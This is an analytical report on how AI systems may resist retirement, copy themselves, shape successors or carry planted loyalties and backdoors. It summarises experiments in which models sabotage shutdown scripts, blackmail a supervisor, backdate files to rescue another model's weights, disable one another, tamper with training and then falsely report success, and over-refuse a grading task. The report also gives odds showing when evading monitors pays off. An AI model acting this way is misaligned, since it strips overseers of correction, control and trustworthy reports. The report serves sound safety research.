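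Software companies automated much of this work long before language models, using programs that run tests, shift traffic between versions and start a rollback when the error rate crosses a limit. People still usually decide when to launch or withdraw a major model. AI systems are used mainly in testing, and Kumarage and colleagues say it is standard practice to use existing language models to judge their successors. A person may still approve each launch, but someone who sees only the scores has little basis for overruling them.

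Automatic rollback catches only the faults that someone decided to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Its pre-launch tests had not detected the problem, but users complained, and OpenAI restored the earlier version within days.

### A biased score that selects for itself

Suppose a company lets an AI module update its customer-service model. Each week the module trains two candidates from the current version and has that version score them. It then puts the higher-scoring candidate into service and deletes the other candidate and the old version. The candidates are equally useful, but one always sounds slightly more certain than the version it was trained from, and the other slightly less. The figures in this example are invented.

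A fair judge would pick each candidate half the time, and the model's tone would vary with no trend. If the judge picks the more certain candidate 60 per cent of the time, then over ten weeks the tone moves, on average, six steps towards certainty and four away from it, a net shift of two steps towards certainty.

But the winner becomes the next judge. Suppose that each step up makes the judge 5 percentage points more likely to favour certainty. After h steps, it picks the more certain candidate with probability 0.6 + 0.05h, so the expected rise in the following week is 0.2 + 0.1h. Added up over n weeks, the expected rise is about

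2 × (1.1ⁿ − 1).

After ten weeks that comes to 3.2 steps instead of two. Keeping the same judge throughout would slow the drift but not stop it. The weekly scores would give little warning, because each judge shares the taste it rewards. Kumarage and colleagues list consistently favourable verdicts on similar models as a sign of dishonest oversight, but here such verdicts appear without any dishonesty.

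Suppose staff notice in week ten that the model states guesses as facts. The module has deleted every earlier version, so staff have nothing to return to. Keeping the last three versions would help little, since those have most of the fault too. A company can go back to a sound version only if it keeps versions for longer than it takes to notice a fault. Storage is rarely a good reason to delete them, since a year of weekly versions of a 119-gigabyte model takes up about 6.2 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Engineers can also use old versions to measure the drift, by giving the same questions to the models from week one and week ten.

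Three dangers are easy to confuse. A system may resist its own replacement, making it hard for people to withdraw. It may remove rivals or safer predecessors, as this module did, leaving people with nothing to go back to. An old agent may also keep running, without taking any action to do so, because nobody has withdrawn it. Most experiments so far have studied resistance.

### Tests of resistance to replacement

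Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published an early set of such tests in December 2024. In some of them, a model working towards an assigned goal learned that its operators planned to replace it with one that had a different goal. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) reports that newer models schemed more on average, though the rates varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 4 regularly checked whether the replacement had gone through, and left notes so that the next version would keep following the same goal. In some runs, an early version of Opus 4 also tried to copy itself.

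That early version schemed so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it. The released version schemed about half as often as the early one when the researchers gave it no goal, or gave it one without emphasizing the goal. When they told the models that nothing but the goal mattered, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they schemed.

Apollo Research has since become less confident about what these tests measure. The tests mostly can't separate what a model is able to do from what it tends to do. Models also noticed flaws in the scenarios. For example, the files that supposedly held a successor's weights were originally far too small, which led some models to conclude that the situation was implausible.

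Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known scenario, in which emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. VentureBeat reported that leading models blackmailed the supervisor in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict with their goal. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic stressed that it had limited the models' options to force a choice. The rates therefore show what models may do when their options are limited, but don't measure how often that happens.

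Palisade Research ran a much plainer test, described in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Each model was given some simple maths problems and warned partway through that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 early runs, which included no instruction to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models sometimes resisted even when given such an instruction. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47 per cent of runs, although the prompt told it to accept shutdown with the task unfinished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, even without it.

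The team later tested 13 models. According to Thorstad's summary, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to comply, o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were trying to finish their task rather than survive. The researchers rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times for each wording. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that triggered the shutdown, so looking around first counted as a failure.

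| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The threat of being wiped made no difference once the instructions were clear, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. Under the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. A commenter on Palisade's post got similar results by telling the model that a grader would award points for allowing the shutdown. With that wording, o3 never avoided shutdown in 100 runs, even when told it would never run again. In Palisade's own tests, a similar warning had made every model resist more.

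Even if an AI system complies in all 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which would matter to a company that shuts down thousands of agents a day.

One critic of Google DeepMind's analysis replied that its explanation wasn't reassuring. The critic argued that a model that resists shutdown so that it can finish its work is reasoning in the way safety researchers have long feared, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers answered that protecting a particular task differs from a general tendency to stay running, and that this test gives no real evidence of the second. That seems right about the test, but the distinction matters less for retirement when a job has no end, because an agent told to keep a website running, for example, always has an unfinished task.

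### Models that protect other models

An AI module that scores other models may protect them even if it has nothing of its own at stake. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on tests of seven models by a team from two Californian universities, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song. Each model had to grade another model or manage the server that held the other model's weights. Doing either job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown, and no prompt suggested preventing it.

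In one scenario, a model had to move files off a server that was about to close, but only files updated in 2025 or later. Another model's weights on the server dated from 2024, so following the rule meant losing them. Gemini 3 Pro moved the other model's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials, and in one case it changed the file's date to make it qualify. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown setting for a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

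The presence of another model also changed how some models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when it had information about another model, and in 1 per cent when it did not.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not always its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Song's team repeated its own Gemini 3 Flash tests with the same set-up, its results also differed, perhaps because Google had changed something behind the interface. A company that checks its AI judge only once could likewise rely on a result that no longer holds.

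The replication also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the employee did not differ significantly from protection of the AI system, which counts against the idea that models protect other AI systems out of loyalty. Song's team suggests, among other explanations, that safety training may have given models too broad an idea of harm, but lenient scoring keeps faulty versions in service whatever the reason for it.

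Training may change the type of misbehaviour more than the overall rate. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate across four types of misbehaviour was 16.3 per cent after the first stage of assistant training and 15.1 per cent after the last. Moving model weights without permission fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, but behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. A company that tested only for moved weights would have seen a large improvement, even though the combined rate barely fell.

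### How much the contrived scenarios matter

Thorstad doubts that Palisade's results are strong evidence about catastrophic risk. The tests used a single task that could not cause serious harm. Once the instructions were clearer, one of the 13 models accounted for most of the remaining resistance, and Google DeepMind's wording removed resistance in the models it tried.

More realistic experiments have found little scheming. Elstner describes four settings in which agents could preserve themselves, acquire resources or guard their goals. Without special prompting, the scheming rate was near zero, apart from 3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompts designed to make agents more independent and goal-driven could raise the rate sharply, but wording taken from real products rarely did. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues,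 2026) tested Gemini models on coding tasks inside Google's own safety-research software and found no unprompted scheming.

Song replies that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. The team also repeated the weights scenario with harnesses that companies use for real work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often moved the files. But the company and the doomed server were still fictional.

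Another reply is that good results can mislead, because models may recognise a test and behave better. Kumarage and colleagues flagged risky behaviour in 71 per cent of their scenarios for GLM-4.7 and 14 per cent for its successor, GLM-5, but could not tell whether the newer model was better behaved or better at noticing tests. Krakovna and colleagues report that the models they tested seldom appeared to recognise the test, which makes their result more convincing than most.

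These findings conflict less than they seem to, because ordinary coding tasks rarely involve deleting another model. An AI module that decides on retirements deals with that situation routinely, so the scenarios are much less artificial for it than for a coding assistant. A company planning to use such a module would learn most by testing it on past retirement decisions where people already know the right answer.

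### Agents that disable one another

An agent may also remove others because they are in its way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour in real use. Researchers asked three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The team repeated the experiment 120 times per model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

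The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept stopping one another's programs and disguised their own software as a rival's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or never settled, while 98 per cent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful endings, agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a person to intervene. Though more capable, Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

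Nobody had threatened these agents with replacement, so their behavior can be explained without assuming a wish to survive. Each had a job that the others' work kept undoing, and disabling the others was a quick way to get it done. Having identical weights did not prevent the conflict. A company could create the same conflict by giving two AI modules authority over one service and telling one to cut costs and the other to reduce errors. Each would have a reason to withdraw any version the other had promoted.

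In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the dispute with a performance contest between their versions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their assignments under an agreement that none of their users had made. Unlike the judge in the customer-service example, this agent biased the selection knowingly.

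### When people do the retiring

Users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to retire, whether or not the model tends to protect itself. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, but many users were attached to the older model, and after protests the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026. If a company promotes the versions that users like best, it will tend to select models that it later struggles to withdraw.

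Anthropic's promise to preserve weights makes retirement less final. It covers models the company has released or used heavily itself, so it would not save the losing candidates in a weekly contest. Restoring an old model also requires software that can still run it. Kahn notes that Anthropic mentions the promise in Claude's written principles and adds that it will look for ways to keep the weights even if the company closes.

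It's uncertain whether such a promise makes models more willing to accept shutdown. The threat of permanent shutdown increased resistance in Palisade's tests but not in Google DeepMind's. Kahn suggests the promise might instead teach Claude to see deletion as something to prevent. That could have contributed to Haiku's refusals, but it can't fully explain them, because models from other companies also protected their peers. The stronger reason to keep weights is that people may need them to restore a sound version or find out when a fault began.

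### Agents that nobody withdraws

An agent can keep running after it is no longer needed, even if it does nothing to resist being shut down. For example, an employee might set up an OpenClaw agent to watch a mailbox, then change jobs and forget about it. With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, the agent runs about 17,500 times a year for as long as someone is billed for the model. It keeps its credentials and continues to read incoming mail, so an attacker could redirect it with a prompt injection long after people have stopped checking its logs.

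Retiring a model does not always stop the agents that run on it. If a provider withdraws a model, an agent set to use that exact version stops working. An agent set to use the provider's latest version switches to the successor and keeps running, with old instructions that nobody has tested on the new model. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's server has no provider to cut it off.

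To retire an agent fully, its owner has to stop its scheduled tasks, cancel its credentials and find any other agents it has started. That is difficult unless the organisation keeps a list of its agents and names a person responsible for each. An AI system that managed retirement would depend on the same list, so it could report that every old version was gone while an unlisted agent was still running.

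## Would AI systems try to copy themselves or shape their successors?

AI agents sometimes copy themselves without being told to, mainly when extra copies are an obvious way to do their job. The few known attempts to copy weights for other reasons occurred in staged tests. These findings are only partly reassuring, because a system with long-term goals might have reason to copy itself, competition between versions could favour those that spread, and people can tell a system to replicate.

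### Tests that never mentioned copying

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied what agents do under ordinary pressure at work. Each agent ran as an online service managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts and stops copies of a service on command. In the first scenario, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its load back to a healthy level. Three copies were enough to do this. The instructions did not mention copying, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where the team works, stressed when it first reported this test in July 2025.

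In the second scenario, an automatic process kept removing copies to free up resources, and the agent had to keep its service available. The process soon removed extra copies of the original service too, so the agent could succeed only by setting up a separate service that the process did not touch. Liu and colleagues published results for this scenario in February 2026, and they match the earlier paper's almost exactly. The two publications therefore describe one set of trials and do not confirm each other.

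The table gives results for some of the models, with ten trials per scenario.

| Model | Busy service: added copies | Busy service: added too many | Shrinking service: added copies | Shrinking service: added too many | Shrinking service: set up a separate one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
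| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 40% |

In the first scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 added an average of two copies per trial and Qwen2.5-72B added 6.6. In the second, their positions nearly reversed, so a company could not predict how freely a model would copy itself in one job from its behavior in another.

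Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents show "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". In the second scenario, 11 of 21 model versions made too many copies at least once, at rates between 30 and 90 per cent. All 21 date from May 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

### When is adding copies a problem?

Adding copies to meet demand is not worrying in itself, since ordinary cloud software does it automatically. These agents had permission to start copies, and the copies stayed on a cluster its owner controlled. Zhang and colleagues' definition of self-replication includes copying the model's weights, but the private models kept running on their developers' servers, so agents using those models copied only the surrounding software.

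Making too many copies wastes money and can crowd out other services, but it may just be carelessness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi relays a remark by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that an AI could cause harm by being sloppy about how many helper agents it starts, even if it wasn't misaligned to begin with.

Copying is more serious if an agent keeps doing it against orders. The researchers tested this by telling agents on the busy service not to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. The share of trials with copying fell from 90 to 20 per cent for o4-mini and from 100 per cent to zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell only from 100 to 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B without its reasoning step, and stayed at 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. (Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped copying altogether, but their figures show this only for 3.7 Sonnet.) The order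 was confusing because it ruled out the obvious way of doing the job but didn't mention copies.

In another version, the instructions warned that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. The rate for o4-mini rose from 20 to 30 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign of self-preservation. But the rise reflects a difference of one trial, which is far too little to support that interpretation.

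The separate services in the second scenario are the most troubling result. The owner wanted to free up resources and keep the service available. An agent that moved out of reach kept the service running but defeated the owner's attempt to free up resources, when it could have reported the conflict. But the researchers scored this as success, and the instructions pushed agents towards it, so it is poor evidence that the models wanted to survive.

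It is unclear whether reasoning before acting makes models less likely to copy themselves. On the busy service, Qwen3-32B made too many copies in 80 per cent of trials with reasoning and 100 per cent without. For the shrinking service, the 2025 paper gives 70 per cent with reasoning and 40 per cent without, but the 2026 report reverses these figures. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, found that reasoning strengthened misaligned motives in newer Qwen models. They measured motives including self-preservation and power-seeking, but did not publish a rate of copying.

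### The search for spontaneous attempts

In December 2025, AISI reported no evidence that models were spontaneously trying to replicate. AISI defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt, but its tests assigned models the component tasks and measured how often they succeeded. Because the finding comes from tests of capability, it is weak evidence of what models would do if they had an incentive to copy themselves.

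The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also said more broadly that no models in the tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That is no longer true of AISI's tests. *Incident Report*, published by AISI in August 2026, describes a hacking challenge run 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

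A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found similar conduct in models from several developers. Every model except Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes built and tested attacks on targets outside its task. These findings are about attacks rather than copying, but they make it harder to assume that a model will take harmful steps only when asked. AISI's April test of what models are inclined to do, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), covered only sabotage of safety research.

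A much larger search also found no copying, though it was not designed to detect it. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The first stage selected transcripts with signs of internet access, so it could have missed a copy a model made inside the company's own network.

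Low rates are also harder to interpret for newer models. In the follow-up to the AISI incident, later Anthropic models misbehaved less but suspected they were being tested much more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that in 43 per cent of transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 per cent.

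### Why a system with goals might copy itself

The main theoretical reason to expect copying is older than large language models. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that systems with very different goals would have reason to adopt some of the same means, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Applied to copying, the argument has five premises:

1. The system has a goal about how the world turns out over a long period.
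2. It can foresee how its actions affect that goal.
3. The goal is less likely to come about if the system stops running.
4. A copy would go on pursuing the goal if the original stopped.
5. The benefit of copying outweighs the cost, including the risk that people notice.

If all five hold, the system has a reason to copy itself whether its goal is to cure a disease or collect stamps, even if it does not fear death. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system needs computing power to pursue any goal, because it cannot run without it.

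The fifth premise depends on the defences. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent estimates a 30 per cent chance of being shut down before it finishes its task, and that making a copy would reduce this to 10 per cent. If staff have a 10 per cent chance of noticing the attempt and stopping everything, copying raises the agent's chance of finishing from 70 per cent to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. If they have a 25 per cent chance of noticing, copying lowers it to 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5 per cent. Good monitoring can therefore make a system that weighs these odds less likely to try copying itself, as well as less likely to succeed.

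Critics can most easily attack the first premise, since present models may not keep stable goals from one conversation to the next. As thezvi explains, Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model works towards a goal its developers reject, from incoherent misalignment. The instrumental argument applies only to the coherent kind. The lack of stable goals is a strong objection for a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh, but a weaker one for an agent with memory files and a lasting assignment, because the assignment can supply the goal.

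The fourth premise can also fail, because a copy with different instructions or memories may pursue a different goal. The Claude instances that locked one another out of shared machines had identical weights. If an agent's goal comes from its prompt, copying only the weights would not copy the goal.

A system might also care about having permission, which would count against copying in the fifth premise. Developers try to train models to care about this, but they cannot yet be sure that the training holds in unfamiliar situations. So the argument does not show that every capable system will copy itself, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that a system with a harmless goal will stay where they put it.

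### Why a successor is harder to trust than a copy

A copy starts with the same weights as the original, so it probably shares any goals stored in them. A successor has different weights and may have different goals. If it is also more capable, the original may be unable to correct it. An AI system that tries to advance its goals would therefore face a similar problem to developers training a new model.

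Peter Salib, a law professor who co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, argued in a 2024 essay, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, that most systems capable of improving themselves would have good reason not to. An improved version could threaten the original, just as a smarter-than-human AI could threaten people. Arbel and colleagues reason similarly in their proposal for companies run by AI systems. They expect an AI manager to give broad authority only to systems that share its goals, and to test new ones, because a misaligned system could take the company's assets.

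A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on what a disloyal successor would do. Suppose a successor would be three times as effective as the original, and let p be the chance that it shares the original's goal. If a successor with other goals merely achieves nothing for the original, building one beats carrying on alone when

3p > 1, so p must exceed one-third.

If it works against the goal as effectively as a loyal one would work for it, the condition becomes

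3p − 3(1 − p) > 1, so p must exceed two-thirds.

One reply to Salib is that a capable system might solve the alignment problem for its own successors. To do so, it would need to understand its own goals well enough to pass them on, and access to its weights would not by itself give it that understanding. A system could also become more capable with less risk to its goals by running more copies of itself, or by improving its harness while keeping its weights, as the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Salib's argument is therefore a better reason to expect systems to be cautious about new weights than to expect them to stop improving.

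The argument also assumes that the AI system can choose whether to have a successor. At present developers make that decision. A model that distrusted its successor could not refuse it, but might have reason to influence or sabotage the successor's training.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a related simulation in which a model worked as a research agent at an AI company. The company had decided, over the agent's objections, to train away part of a model's capacity for introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. In one of these, it disabled the planned change and then reported that the training had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 secretly backed up a checkpoint in one run. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, but each interfered openly in 2 to 13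 of its 20 runs.

The researchers searched for a scenario that would provoke this behaviour, partly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates are not typical. The agent's recorded objection was also about the welfare of the model being trained, not the survival of the agent's own goals. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that some models will change a later model against orders and hide the change.

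### The logical obstacle to trusting an equal

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of the trust problem. They imagined an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal, and that wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot check the successor's future actions one by one because it does not yet know what they will be, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

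If the successor uses the same system of proof, the agent has to prove that its own system never proves anything false. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, makes this impossible for any system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Under the theorem, if such a system can prove that a particular statement is true whenever it is provable in the system, then the system can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this guarantee for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

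The agent can give such a guarantee for a successor with a weaker proof system. But that successor could only approve one weaker still, so each generation would lose reasoning power. A stronger successor is even harder to approve than an equal one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some settings, but left the general problem open.

The theorem does not prevent real AI systems from building successors, because these systems act without proofs. They would have to rely on tests, as developers do, and a successor that recognised the tests could mislead its AI predecessor, just as it could mislead a person.

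### Selection without intention

AI systems can also become more widespread without any of them aiming to spread. Natural selection needs three conditions: individuals vary, offspring inherit the differences, and some differences lead to more offspring. Suppose one variant of an agent starts as 1 per cent of the population and, in each round of copying, leaves 1.2 copies for every one its rival leaves. After 26 rounds, it will make up more than half the population.

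The conditions hold to different degrees on the four surfaces.

| Surface | Variation | Inheritance | Differing success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Little from exact copying, more from fine-tuning | Nearly perfect in copies, partial after further training | People run some open-weight models far more than others; self-directed spread has occurred only in tests |
| Code | Agents can edit their own code | Strong, since unedited lines carry over | Met in research systems, where test scores decide which agents have offspring |
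| Training data | Models write different text | Partial, since traits often weaken | Developers select models and data; nobody has shown that traits win by spreading better |
| Deployment | Agents edit their prompts and memory | Strong for copied files, weaker for reworded messages | Companies keep some versions and withdraw others; messages have competed in tests |

Liu and colleagues observed variation and a form of inheritance in deployed agents. They let OpenClaw agents built on four models use the social network Moltbook for 48 hours. Agents running on MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote their core instructions the most, and those on weaker models read posts without changing their files. Starting agents with a strict file greatly reduced the rewriting.

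The researchers then gave one of the MiniMax agents' rewritten files to other models. With the file, 10 of 30 prompt injections worked on Qwen3-32B, down from 16 without it. The inherited change helped here, perhaps because many popular Moltbook posts discussed security. But selection would preserve such a change in a population of agents only if it helped them persist or multiply.

All three conditions are therefore already met where people or their tests select among AI systems, as in the archive of self-editing agents or a company's choice between versions. No population of AI systems is known to be spreading by itself in the wild, but if one became established, its members would probably differ enough for selection to begin.

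Selection also weakens the objection that AI systems have no stable goals. Arbel and colleagues expect AI-run companies whose agents pursue conflicting goals to waste their resources and fail, while those that pursue a coherent goal survive. A population of agents could similarly come to behave as if it wanted to persist, because the variants that didn't behave this way had disappeared.

### People can supply the motive

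A model that would never copy itself unprompted may still do so when told to. Air and colleagues, who instructed their agents to copy themselves, treat deliberate release by people as a separate threat from agents replicating on their own initiative.

Refusals offer limited protection because people can try again. In those experiments, Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 per cent of the time against the first target. If each attempt independently had that chance of refusal, someone who tried five times would have a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.62⁵) of getting at least one acceptance.

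This limits what anyone can conclude from scores that include motive. Huang and colleagues multiply measures of misaligned motive, harmful capability and skill at evading monitors. Across 13 models, the result correlated with failure rates in simulated scenarios (0.84). Under that formula, a model with no misaligned motive poses no risk. The formula suits their subject, AI systems that escape control by pursuing their own aims, but it would badly underestimate the risk from a model that replicates because a criminal tells it to.

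A model's own tendency to copy itself matters most when the model is private and runs inside its developer's network, where few people could tell it to replicate and it may already have access to much of what it needs. The intentions of users matter more for an open-weight model. If 100,000 people download a model that can replicate, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing it to do so, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

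## Which risks follow from which route?

The routes lead to different harms on different timescales. A stolen weights file is dangerous as soon as a criminal can run it, whereas deleting an old version does no damage until the new one fails.

| Route | Main harm | Who could cause it | When people would notice | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody can shut down every copy; criminals use the model without its provider's safeguards | A thief, an insider, someone who releases a replicator, or the model itself | Within hours for a noisy worm, perhaps never for a quiet theft | Rarely, once outsiders hold the file | Strong for open models on weakly defended machines; no known case of a private model taking its own weights |
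| Code | Hidden faults in later models, or loyalty to a person or group | An insider, an intruder, a misaligned model, or a careless engineer | Often after the next model is in use | Partly: correcting the code is quick, but the model needs retraining | Good for accidents, mostly argument for sabotage |
| Training data | Many models share one flaw | Anyone whose text companies collect, or nobody in particular | Often only when something sets the flaw off | Sometimes, at high cost | Strong for simple triggers and preferences, weak for long-term goals |
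| Deployment | Wasted resources, disrupted services, agents with no owner | A user, an attacker or a careless agent | Usually within days, but years for a forgotten agent | Mostly, apart from lost data | Strong for disruption and for spread in tests, weak for populations that sustain themselves |
| Retirement | No safe version to fall back on | A company that automates deletion, a biased AI judge or an intruder | When somebody needs the old version | Only if a sound backup survives | Moderate, and mostly from staged tests |

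### Copied weights

A single copy of a model's weights is enough for a criminal to misuse it. A company that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but a criminal with the weights on a private machine avoids these controls and can train the model to stop refusing. Copying can also make a system impossible to shut down, but only when there are so many copies, in so many places, that nobody can be sure of finding them all.

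The harm depends on whether the model was private. Criminals can already download an open-weight model, so a replicator that carries one gives them wider reach and more persistence but no new skills. If the model was private, the theft itself may cause most of the harm, whether or not the stolen copy goes on to copy itself.

Defenders cannot recall stolen model weights, though they can sometimes clean up after a worm. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, so they fit on an ordinary hard disk. Someone who holds a copy can delete it but can't prove that no others exist.

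### Faults and loyalties in later models

A fault in training code takes longer to cause harm, because the company first has to train a model with that code and release it. Finding the fault can take even longer, as with the error in Anthropic's reward code that affected three models.

An insider could use the same access to make a model loyal to a person or group. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The crudest subversion is a political slant, which ordinary tests can find fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because it affects the model's behavior only when a trigger is present. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger and would look for ways to help its beneficiary in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable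 or aware enough for this, but might be in the near future.

Attackers are expected to work mainly by poisoning training data, so this risk involves both code and data. Outsiders can try this too, but an insider may also control the code that filters the data, rewards the model's answers and tests the trained model.

A loyalty is worse than a random fault of the same size because its effects all favour the same side. If several ministries used one model, a random fault would cause scattered errors, some of which would bring complaints. A loyalty to one politician could tilt thousands of decisions in that politician's favour, and each might look reasonable by itself. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question small test models rarely detected such a loyalty, even when they knew whom it served. They also found that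 a monitor that read the training data could pick out the planted examples, so a company may have a better chance of catching a loyalty before training than afterwards.

Flawed data can also put the same fault into many companies' models, because the companies collect much of the same public text. Malicious public text has already affected at least one model outside a laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed such text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, trained on it and became vulnerable to users trying to get past its safeguards.

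Unlike that case, many would have no culprit, because everyone involved would be doing something ordinary. Suppose thousands of people post text written by a model with an odd habit, and several companies later train on it. Customers who switch to another company's model may get the same flaw, and engineers who compare several models may miss it because the models agree.

Retraining may not fix the problem either, because the work a faulty model has already done remains. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that Chinese intelligence has corrupted through its training data. It writes flawed software across the American economy for nine months before researchers find out, and the victims then rewrite years of infrastructure because they cannot tell safe code from unsafe. This outcome is probably too pessimistic, since engineers could use an unrelated model to check the most important systems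 first, but checking nine months of software would still be a huge job.

### Disruption and lost fallbacks

People usually notice problems in deployment soonest, because somebody receives a large bill or loses a service. Liu and colleagues list the risks as uncontrolled spread, excessive use of resources and disruption of other critical services, especially when agents ignore quotas or orders not to multiply. Agents can cause some of these problems without copying themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of case studies, describes agents that used up resources in endless loops, and one that deleted its owner's entire mail server because somebody else asked it to.

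Stopping the agents ends most of the harm, though it doesn't restore the mail. Who can stop them depends on where they run. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes three settings. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can act alone. When several organisations share a platform, no single one controls all the agents. The open internet has no central authority, so an agent with no owner is hardest to deal with there.

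Losing an old version does no harm until the current version fails, so the loss is easy to accept. A backup may not help if the faulty system could write to it. Matsuoka warns that agents' credentials may also let them damage backups, and that restoring a contaminated backup can bring the original problem back.

### How one route can open another

Altered code can let altered data through. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents, and a planted trigger needs 250 documents to take hold, as in the tests by Souly and colleagues. An attacker would have to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past the filter, but only 250 if someone had added an exception that covers them. A reviewer of the code would see a plausible exception, and a reviewer of the data would see documents that had passed the filter. Removing the exception later would fix the code but leave the trigger in the trained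 model. If an AI module had deleted the older versions by then, the company would have no sound model to return to.

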